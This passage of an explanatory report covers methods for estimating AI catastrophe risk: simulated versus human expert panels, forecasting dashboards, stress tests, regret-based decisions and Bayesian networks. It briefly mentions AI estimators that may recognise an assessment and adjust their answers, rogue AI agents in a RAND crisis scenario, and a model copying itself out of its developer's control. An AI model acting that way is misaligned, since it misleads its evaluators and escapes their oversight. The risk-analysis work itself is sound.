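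The language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These shortfalls compound because the quantities are multiplied together to calculate total risk. If a simulated panel put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage at half the human figures, its total would be one eighth of theirs, even if the two panels agreed on every probability. In SaferAI's comparison, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times larger than the increase based on the model's.

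The simulated experts also agreed with each other more and gave narrower ranges, especially at high levels of AI capability, where the human estimates had increasingly long tails. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense because the prompt specified that the model could do all the easier tasks too. The human estimates rose more smoothly with capability, but the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise each estimate a little.

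Lorenz and Fritz found that language models are not always too cautious, so analysts can't simply adjust for caution. When they repeated the ransomware study with two other models, for the most capable attackers Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher counts than the human experts, while GPT-5.1 stayed close to them. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's study, so the two teams overlap.) In their rerun of the Cybench study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 16.6 between the two human groups. On sea-level rise, which has a much longer research record, both models estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human panel estimated 120.

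Lorenz and Fritz also tested the simulated panels on questions with known answers by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and having a panel estimate it from the other agents' scores. For the two leading models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score. The panels lost most of this skill when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, which suggests that the estimates relied on the models' prior information about the agents and not just on patterns in the scores.

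That is a good result, but filling a gap in a table of benchmark scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool. Even on the benchmark task, the panels' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Treating them as 90 percent ranges in a simulation would greatly understate the uncertainty.

The invented specialists on a simulated panel disagree less than their different roles suggest. Before any discussion, different specialists running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same specialist running on different models differed by 4.8. After a discussion, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only shrank to 4.4. Using two or three different models is therefore a better way to get a second opinion than inventing more specialists.

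One clear advantage of simulated panels is that analysts can question and rerun them cheaply. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of capability.

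### Forecasts of catastrophe

SaferAI splits a risk into steps and asks experts to estimate each one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, mostly asks them about the outcome itself. Asking about the outcome directly lets experts account for things a risk model leaves out, such as defenders reacting to the first attacks, but makes it harder to see where they disagree.

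The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimates were for 2028, according to the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If those yearly rates held for ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be 3 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher one.

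We can't tell from the historical record which figure is closer. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But by the rule in the first section, ruling out a rate of 1.5 percent a year would take about 200 years without an attack.

Researchers can test parts of a risk scenario by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some evidence against a large effect on beginners, and it is more direct than any expert's opinion. It doesn't refute the forecast of 1.5 percent, which depended on abilities the models might gain later and covered skilled attackers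 as well as novices. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

A trial of this size can also miss a moderate effect. Suppose two groups of 75 people attempt a task, and AI raises the true success rate from 20 to 30 percent. The trial would miss this difference, at the usual level of statistical significance, about seven times in ten. That increase in the success rate of one step would raise the total risk by half if everything else stayed the same.

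In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to automate its forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. The models search the web for evidence, and the system runs every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The table shows the models' first estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity, next to human experts' answers to a similar question from a few months earlier.

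| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the individual AI models' estimates ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), so the choice of model affects the estimate as much as the choice between models and people. Assuming AI capabilities in six months would be well above each model's own median forecast raised the estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42.

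Definitions can matter even more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, over 20 times AIRO's figure. But MIT's examples of catastrophe include a million deaths, $100 billion in damage and the collapse of democratic norms, while AIRO's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. Both sets of numbers could be right, and a regulator who compared them without reading the definitions would be misled.

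One reason to take AIRO seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. However, a benchmark can score only questions that have already been settled, and skill on those is weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event in 2050. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will do little to show whether a forecast of 0.47 percent or one of 5 percent was more accurate.

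Anyone can check today whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Passing this check doesn't show that they are accurate, but if they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months was 0.01 percent. Together with the table, this implies a yearly risk of about 0.14 percent for the rest of the decade, 0.29 percent from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14 percent again after that. A forecaster could defend that pattern, perhaps by arguing that the danger peaks while the technology is new.

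Jackson and colleagues warn of a different problem, circularity when AI systems estimate the risk from AI systems. It came up at a workshop they organised for 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The estimators share designs with the systems under assessment, and more capable estimators may recognise the purpose of the exercise and adjust their answers. All four of AIRO's original models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products are being assessed. The participants didn't want to rule out such estimates, because few human experts understand both AI and the relevant field, but they wanted human oversight and more testing.

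### Checking a model before the catastrophe

Analysts can't check a model of AI catastrophe risk against historical records, as they can with a flood model, and the model's purpose is to prevent the event that would test it. The workshop didn't resolve this problem, but it produced several partial checks.

One check is backtesting, in which analysts compare a model's predictions with past events. Where the worst outcome has never occurred, they can use smaller incidents. Suppose a success in the running example becomes a catastrophe only if a fourth step also works, and experts put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. The model then predicts 12 ordinary successes a year and one catastrophe in 83 years. Analysts can compare the 12 with real cases every year and count the attempts that failed earlier, but they learn almost nothing about the fourth step. If its true probability is 1 in 100, a catastrophe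 will occur about every eight years, yet the predicted number of ordinary successes would match the record just as well.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* similarly combines past cases with a pilot survey of experts. It models data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, and identifies the main bottleneck as finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. The past cases can anchor the damage estimates, but AI's effect on this bottleneck remains a matter of judgement.

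Workshop participants noted that sources on smaller incidents differ widely on how much damage was done, and that incident databases often don't record whether attackers used AI. Soon there may be no attacks without AI to compare with. Jackson and colleagues expect that estimates of uplift will then depend on trials with recruited participants. They suggest comparing each trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because afterwards it is no longer an independent check.

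Sensitivity analysis can be done without observed outcomes. The analyst varies one input at a time across its plausible range and sees how much the result changes. Before the new model's release, the expected loss in the running example was $24 million. It would be $18 million to $30 million with 150 to 250 attempts a year, $16 million to $32 million with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 for the third step, and $12 million to $96 million with a loss per success of $1 million to $8 million. The loss per success changes the result most, so the next expert interview should be about losses.

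Because the inputs are multiplied together, a 10 percent error in any of them causes a 10 percent error in the total. An input adds more uncertainty than another only if its range is wider, so the analysis depends on the ranges being accurate. If a language model gave a range of $1.8 million to $2.2 million for the loss, the analysis would no longer show the most important uncertainty.

The workshop also recommended checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different people make the estimates. Suppose a human panel predicts that a new AI model will double the success rate of the third step and quadruple the loss per success. On a logarithmic scale, the loss accounts for two thirds of the increase in risk. Now suppose a simulated panel agrees about the third step but estimates a new loss 70 percent lower than the human panel's, the largest gap SaferAI found for quantities.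 The loss then rises by only a fifth, and the third step accounts for 79 percent of the increase. Defenders' priority would shift from limiting damage to blocking the third step. A ranking that changes this easily should not guide how anyone allocates a budget. A stable ranking is more useful, though every panel's model could still omit the same route.

That is a reason to build several models with different structures. Similar results can reasonably increase confidence, and where the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumption matters. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different estimates of the total damage but still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which is sometimes enough to make a decision.

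Bayesian model averaging is the formal way to combine them. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists use it to merge predictions, with more weight for models that have predicted well:

P(y | D) = Σₖ P(y | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D)

Here y is the outcome of interest, D is the data so far, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the models. The weight of each model, P(Mₖ | D), is proportional to its initial weight times the probability of the data under that model.

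The two fault trees from earlier are a simple example. The original tree predicts 12 successes a year, and the tree with a bypass around the second and third steps predicts about 30. An analyst who finds them equally plausible gives each a weight of 50 percent. If investigators then count 22 successes in a year, the original tree's weight falls to 9 percent and the bypass tree's rises to 91 percent. With these new weights, the average prediction for the next year is about 28.

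Averaging models helps much less for catastrophes, because the data barely change the weights. Suppose one model puts the yearly risk at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. After five years without a catastrophe, equal weights become 51 and 49 percent. The average, about 0.5 percent, still depends almost entirely on the weights the analyst chose at the start, so it would be more honest to show decision-makers both models' estimates. Averaging also can't help if the right model isn't in the set. For example, two trees that both lack the bypass would share all the weight.

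Several participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building on so little data. A model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs, like SaferAI's ransomware model, has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, and estimating the correlations would mean asking the same few experts even harder questions. But a model that covers only a few scenarios leaves out part of the risk, so participants suggested reading many current results as lower bounds, which are adequate for comparing safeguards but can't show that a system is safe.

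With nine experts, a sensible compromise might be to have two separate teams each build a short model, instead of one team building a long one. The Cybench groups show how much a second team can reveal, even with exactly the same evidence as the first.

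## Scenario analysis and decisions without agreed probabilities

The two teams in the Cybench study could not agree on how much a capable AI model would help criminals, and a company or regulator may have to act before anyone settles the question. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is little help in that position. As Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, explains, it chooses the action a with the highest average benefit:

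a* = arg maxₐ Σₛ U(a, s) × p(s)

U(a, s) is the benefit of action a in a possible future s, and p(s) is the probability of that future. Without p(s), analysts cannot compare actions by their average benefit.

Scenario methods assign probabilities later or not at all. Narrative scenarios are stories that help a group notice risks. Stress tests fix one event and estimate the damage it would cause. Exploratory modelling runs a computer model through many possible futures to find the ones in which a policy fails. In Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, probabilities and damages, narratives supply the scenarios and stress tests supply the damages.

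### Stories that find risks

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe the usual procedure for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks:

1. Participants choose a few driving forces, which are the trends or events that will shape the future most.
2. They combine these forces in every consistent way and write a story about how each combination could unfold.
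3. They discuss which risks each story creates or makes worse.
4. They plan how to respond.

Two forces with two values each give four stories. In the running example, the forces could be AI progress and the quality of defences. Suppose fast progress raises the probability of the second step from 0.4 to 0.5 and of the third from 0.3 to 0.7, and doubles the loss per success to $4 million. Suppose also that better defences halve the probability of the second step. The losses below are an addition to the narrative method, included for later use.

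| Expected loss a year | Defences as they are | Better defences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $24 million | $12 million |
| Fast AI progress | $140 million | $70 million |

Koessler and Schuett reviewed more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They left out techniques that neglect rare, extreme events and many designed for hardware failures. They favoured qualitative techniques because an AI catastrophe has never happened and its likelihood is hard to quantify, although they wanted companies to at least attempt numerical estimates. They included scenario analysis because analysts using it work forward from present trends and can find harms that nobody has identified yet, whereas a fault tree has to start from a known harm.

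They also thought the scenarios could be useful later, because the company can take it as a warning if events keep following one of the more dangerous ones. They recommended writing scenarios for periods from a few months to several years, and for emergencies such as a leaked model or one that escapes onto the internet.

They endorsed scenario analysis with reservations. They found little evidence that scenarios produced this way come true, and the method gives no guidance on which driving forces to pick, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. They rated scenario analysis "recommended" and risk matrices "strongly recommended". That order is debatable because matrices can misrank risks badly, though a matrix can only rank risks that somebody has already found.

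The American research organisation RAND has run the largest series of AI crisis exercises described here. Girven reported in October 2025 that it had run its nine scenarios 52 times in a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 people each time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one scenario, in which players act as senior US security officials and advise the president after rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. A key need that emerged was to identify who was behind the attack. This finding is useful because a government that blames the wrong country could make the damage far worse, and a model made up of attempts, steps and losses leaves out that mistake.

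Canada's Privy Council Office held a similar full-day exercise with a think tank in spring 2025, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary. A literature review cited by CFG, a European think tank that writes its own AI scenarios, found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standardised frameworks. Two groups can therefore produce different lists of risks with no agreed way to tell which is better.

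### Pricing one event

A stress test examines one event without requiring anyone to estimate its probability. The organiser describes the event in detail, and the participants estimate their losses and explain how they would respond. The organiser then adds up the losses and looks for weaknesses that several participants share. For the running example, the event might be that attackers discover the bypass around the second and third steps and triple their attempts to 600 in the same year. With a success rate of 0.148 and a loss of $2 million per success, losses would total $178 million, compared with $24 million in a normal year.

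The Bank of England regularly tests banks and payment firms in this way. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists a 2022 test in which corrupted data disrupted retail payments, and a 2026 test in which a cloud provider fails. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank might test the effects of AI next. By late November the Bank had confirmed that its 2027 test would include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88 percent of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have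 shown how hard AI agents are to control.

The 2022 test found that, besides preparing another way to send a failed payment, firms should prepare to soften its effects, for example by giving customers credit. That advice applies whether the cause is a software fault, a criminal or an AI agent.

The timetable suits AI less well than it suits cloud outages, because findings about AI go out of date faster. The 2026 test runs all year and will report in summer 2027. If the 2027 test keeps to the same schedule, its findings about AI will appear in mid-2028, when attackers will already be using newer models. The Bank has also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents, which should produce some lessons sooner.

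### Asking insurers about disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes extending stress testing to AI catastrophes across the American economy. Insurers would price hypothetical AI disasters the way they already price terrorist attacks.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to share extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which it publishes a detailed attack scenario and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury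 specifies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Estimated losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.

Carpenter and his co-authors argue that AI war games usually describe a scenario without estimating its losses, whereas insurers have the staff, data and habits to do so. Repeating the exercise each year builds that skill. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Lloyd's of London runs comparable exercises without government pressure, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated total of more than 700 insurers that answered the Treasury in 2017.

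The data call covers the loss from the attack but not its probability. If a $240 billion disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $240 million a year. At 1 in 100,000, it is $2.4 million. An insurer or regulator would treat these two risks very differently, but the data call would report the same loss for both.

An earlier theoretical paper fills this gap. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would have one group write catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate both their likelihood and their cost. They start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time t:

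X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Possible disasters fall into three groups: those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. Estimates based on history alone cover only the third. Each round of scenario writing moves some disasters from the first group to the second, where underwriters can begin to price them.

One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, so the exercise would have to expand until it hardly resembled the terrorism programme. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the damage would often be of a familiar kind, since a hospital without computers loses roughly the same amount whether or not an AI model wrote the malware. They also point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in autumn 2001. The first reply is convincing for outages and thefts but weaker for a disaster larger than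 any insurers have paid for. Insurers also have little reason to count harm that no policy covers.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data. Unlike hypothetical disasters, a database would provide real frequencies. But it would contain nothing about harms that have not happened, and its frequencies would go out of date as models and attackers changed.

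### Choosing by regret

Suppose the developer in the running example can buy a safeguard for $20 million a year that halves all losses. The developer takes seriously three of the four futures above: slow progress, fast progress, and slow progress with better defences. Its advisers cannot agree on the probabilities of these futures.

A simple rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, finds this rule often too conservative. The alternative is to use regret, which *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) defines as the difference between the outcome of a decision and the best outcome that was possible. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret in any future and chooses the option for which it is smallest.

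| Future | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Regret without | Regret with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $24 million | $32 million | 0 | $8 million |
| Fast progress | $140 million | $90 million | $50 million | 0 |
| Better defence | $12 million | $26 million | 0 | $14 million |
| **Largest regret** | | | **$50 million** | **$14 million** |

Under this rule, the developer should buy the safeguard, because it can lose at most $14 million by doing so, while going without could cost it $50 million more than necessary. Adding the fourth future, fast progress with better defences, would not change either number.

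The worst-case rule and the regret rule agree here, but they would disagree if the safeguard cost $60 million. The worst outcome would then cost $130 million with the safeguard and $140 million without it, so the worst-case rule would still favour buying it. The regret rule would reject the purchase, because buying would improve the worst case by only $10 million and would leave the developer with $54 million of regret if defences improved.

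The table also shows how closely the advisers need to agree. If only slow and fast progress are possible and p is the probability of fast progress, the $20 million safeguard is worth its cost when 50p is greater than 8(1 − p), or when p is above about 14 percent. If the alternative to fast progress is better defence, the threshold is 22 percent. An adviser who says 30 percent and another who says 70 percent can therefore both support the safeguard. If one says 5 percent and the other 30 percent, their estimates lead to different decisions, and more research is worth paying for.

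Regret depends on which futures are on the list. With the three futures in the table, the safeguard is acceptable under the rule at any price up to $38 million. Adding a future with losses of $1 billion raises that limit to $253 million, however improbable that future is. A decision-maker who leaves out probabilities therefore has to choose the futures more carefully, and should check whether one extreme future determines the result.

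### Running many futures

Robust decision making replaces a short list of futures with a very long one. Lempert and Popper developed it at RAND from the early 1990s, while one worked on climate change and the other on Eastern Europe's move to market economies. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate.

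The analyst starts with a proposed policy and a model of the problem, then runs the model for many combinations of the uncertain inputs. Lempert puts the number of runs at thousands to millions. In a step called scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the results for simple conditions shared by most of the runs in which the policy fails. The analyst then changes the policy to deal with those conditions, or chooses signposts that would show they are approaching, and runs the model again.

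A version with 27 futures is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the developer has bought the $20 million safeguard and wants to keep its total yearly cost, including remaining losses, below $100 million. There may be 100, 200 or 400 attempts a year. The third step may succeed with probability 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and each successful attempt may cost $2 million, $4 million or $8 million. The success probabilities of the first two steps stay at 0.5 and 0.4.

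The policy fails in seven of the 27 futures. Six of those seven have at least 200 attempts, a probability of at least 0.6 for the third step, and a loss of at least $4 million per success. Only eight futures meet all three conditions, so together the conditions are a good guide to where the policy fails. After the new model's release, the running example only just meets them, with 200 attempts, a probability of 0.6 and a loss of $4 million per success. The total cost is then still only $68 million, but it would rise to $116 million if attempts or losses doubled again. The developer now knows which numbers to monitor and can prepare a second safeguard before it needs one.

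Unlike the share of failures in a Monte Carlo simulation, the 26 percent here (7 out of 27) does not estimate a probability, because the analyst chose the 27 combinations for coverage.

Few people, if any, have applied the full method to AI governance. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, mentions no existing example. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies need this sort of testing because they concentrate on preventing failures and barely cover what happens next. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in such scenarios.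 The public authority running it would check their plans for gaps and overlaps, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. He has not run any simulations of this proposal.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, but it varies the policies instead of the futures. It considers 31 possible measures against political manipulation with AI, which allow about two billion combinations. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given set of measures were in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings scored the improvement. A search algorithm then looked for good sets based on this score, cost and public support. With equal weights it chose a few cheap and popular measures, and with more weight on reducing harm it chose many. But each harm had only three stories,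 all set about five years ahead in the United States, so a set of measures that does well in them might do badly in a fourth. The scores also measure how much less harmful a story seems to readers, not how much harm a law would prevent.

### Vivid stories and missing futures

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often rate a specific chain of events as more likely than one of the events in it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has five details and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario is only about 33 percent likely. Workshop participants who spend a day on one vivid AI attack could easily overestimate how likely it is.

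Carpenter and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* that underwriters would restrain such fears if they worked independently of the people who write the stories. Separating the two jobs is sensible, but it only helps if underwriters estimate probabilities, which the terrorism data call does not require. Underwriters can also have the same fears, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. A further precaution is to ask for the probability of the broad event, such as any week-long failure of a large cloud provider, before showing anyone the detailed version. That probability is then an upper limit on the estimate for the detailed version.

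Any chosen set of futures may omit the one that happens. The LessWrong proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to planning a game of Othello around the opponent's most likely moves, which fails if the opponent plays something else. It recommends simulating far more futures, but this helps only with variation that the model allows, and the model behind the 27 futures above does not include a bypass. The proposal also acknowledges that if many organisations adopted one shared model, they could all be unprepared for the same event.

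A better reply is to prefer safeguards that work whatever the cause of the damage, since choosing them does not require the developer to foresee a change such as the bypass. Suppose the developer can choose between two safeguards that cost $20 million each. One halves the damage from every successful attack, for example through backups and faster repairs. The other halves the probability of the second step. The total cost is the same with either safeguard in all three futures in the regret table. If attackers discover the bypass under slow progress, the yearly loss without any safeguard is $59 million. The first safeguard reduces the total cost to about $50 million, but the second raises it to about $70 million because many attackers no longer need the step it defends.

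### Whether a risk is below a limit

Unweighted scenarios cannot show that a risk is acceptably small. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs, and they outline a system in which regulators compare a developer's results with limits set in advance. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance per year of losing more than $100 million. In the regret table, losses exceed $100 million in one future without the safeguard and in none with it. The table doesn't show whether the developer meets the limit, because it gives no probabilities and might omit worse futures.

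Defenders of scenarios can reply that some limits apply to consequences instead of probabilities. The Bank of England revised its tolerance for disruption to payments after its 2022 test. A stress test can show whether a firm would stay within such a tolerance in a given event. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine fixed requirements of this kind with probability estimates. A requirement to survive a named event is easier to check than a claim that the event is rare, and for AI it may be more credible for now. But it covers only named events, and a regulator who wants to know whether the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 percent still needs a probability and a way to revise it when new evidence arrives.

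## Bayesian networks and updating on new evidence

A Bayesian network gives a regulator a probability to compare with a limit and a rule for updating that probability when a test result or incident report arrives. This rule is one of the main reasons Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to heatmaps, fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network consists of nodes, which represent uncertain quantities, and arrows, which show what each quantity depends on. An arrow runs from a parent node to the node that depends on it. Every node has a list of possible states. A node with parents also has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each state for every combination of the parents' states. A node without parents has only a starting probability for each state, called a prior.

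In the Monte Carlo section, a single ability of the AI model could drive all three steps of an attack. A network turns that ability into a node:

```
                  Capability
      ┌───────────┬────┴──────┬───────────┐
      ▼           ▼           ▼           ▼
 Test result    Step 1 ───► Step 2 ───► Step 3
```

The analyst doesn't know whether the model's capability is high or low and starts with equal odds. There is also a test of whether the model can do a dangerous task, which 80 percent of high-capability systems and 20 percent of low-capability systems pass. The tables for all the nodes fit into one:

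| Capability | Passes the test | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Step 3, given steps 1 and 2 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

The probability of any complete set of states is the product of one entry from each node's table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Five yes-or-no quantities have 32 possible combinations, so an analyst without a network would have to estimate 31 probabilities. This network needs only nine, the prior and eight entries in the table, because it leaves out some arrows. For example, the analyst draws no arrow from the test result to the steps, on the assumption that the test is informative about attacks only through what it shows about capability.

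Before the test, the success rate is the average of 0.21 and 0.006, which is 0.108. When the result arrives, the analyst applies Bayes' rule:

P(high | pass) = P(pass | high) × P(high) / P(pass) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall chance of a pass, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. A pass raises the probability of high capability to 0.8, so the estimated success rate becomes 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.006, or about 0.169. A failure lowers that probability to 0.2 and the estimated success rate to about 0.047. With 200 attempts a year and a loss of $2 million per success, the expected annual loss is $43 million before the result, $68 million after a pass and $19 million after a failure.

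The rule also works backwards from harm to its causes, which Jackson and colleagues call diagnostic reasoning. If investigators pick one attempt at random and find that it succeeded, the probability of high capability rises from 50 to 97 percent. If the attempt failed, it falls only to 44 percent, because most attempts fail whether or not capability is high.

It can be easy to count the same evidence twice. Passing a second test raises the probability of high capability from 80 to 94 percent, provided that the two tests are independent once capability is known. If the second test reuses most of the tasks from the first, it adds very little evidence. The network can represent this overlap with an arrow between the two results, but only if the analyst knows about it.

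### A proposal for risk thresholds

In their January 2026 white paper, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model has become too risky. They object that AI companies define their thresholds with words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and often don't say what a model's effect should be compared with. Only a few companies have used numbers. The AI company Magic sets one threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity, but the company later dropped that threshold.

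The white paper's sample threshold concerns AI changing attackers' methods rapidly, dramatically, or so much that defenders cannot keep up. Jackson and colleagues admit that this wording has some of the weaknesses they criticise. To address this, they divide the threshold into measurable variables, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and give each variable a few states. They draw arrows between the variables and fill in the probability tables with evidence from benchmarks, red teaming, incident records and experts. The last node might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, each with a probability. This is more informative than a single heatmap rating, although people still have to decide what counts as intolerable.

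One way to combine an expert's opinion with data is to treat the opinion as a small imaginary dataset. Suppose an expert puts the probability of success at the third step of the running example at 0.3, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of 20 observations. It then counts as 6 successes in 20 attempts. If a trial finds 12 successes in another 20, the new estimate is 18 out of 40, or 0.45. If the analyst had given the opinion the weight of 100 observations, the same trial would have raised the estimate only to 0.35. The choice of weight is also a judgement, and it determines how quickly the network's estimates change with new data.

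The case study models phishing with a Bayesian network. One branch covers how AI helps attackers, including through realistic messages, personal targeting, automation and a larger volume of attacks. Another covers defences such as email filters and staff training. The branches meet at a node for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

The evidence for these nodes is uneven. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and co-workers in which 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system. Human experts did about as well, and traditional attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the increase alone doesn't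 show how much AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate phishing because their publishers sell protection against it.

By a simple calculation, the share of AI-written messages that led to a click would fall from 54 to about 1.5 percent if the detector screened every message. It would be 41 percent if only a quarter of the targets had such a filter, and 15 percent if three quarters did. The result depends mostly on how many organisations use a good filter, which neither half of the experiment measured. The white paper lists the cost of defences and the odds that organisations apply them properly among the things to find out.

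The phishing network illustrates how a model could be structured, but it does not provide a validated estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe their own experiments as small "toy" models and say that no standard method exists for translating evaluation results into probabilities. They propose several checks for later versions, including whether the arrows match known attack sequences, whether important variables are missing, and whether the network would have predicted incidents that happened after it was built. The last check is the most demanding and the most convincing, because a team can satisfy the others by relying only on its own judgment.

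### SaferAI's ransomware network

SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which section 5 used to compare human and simulated experts, is a network with numbers in it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a benchmark score B at the top, with arrows to the attack steps, the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. Experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, so the probability of a successful attack is:

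P(success) = Πᵢ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

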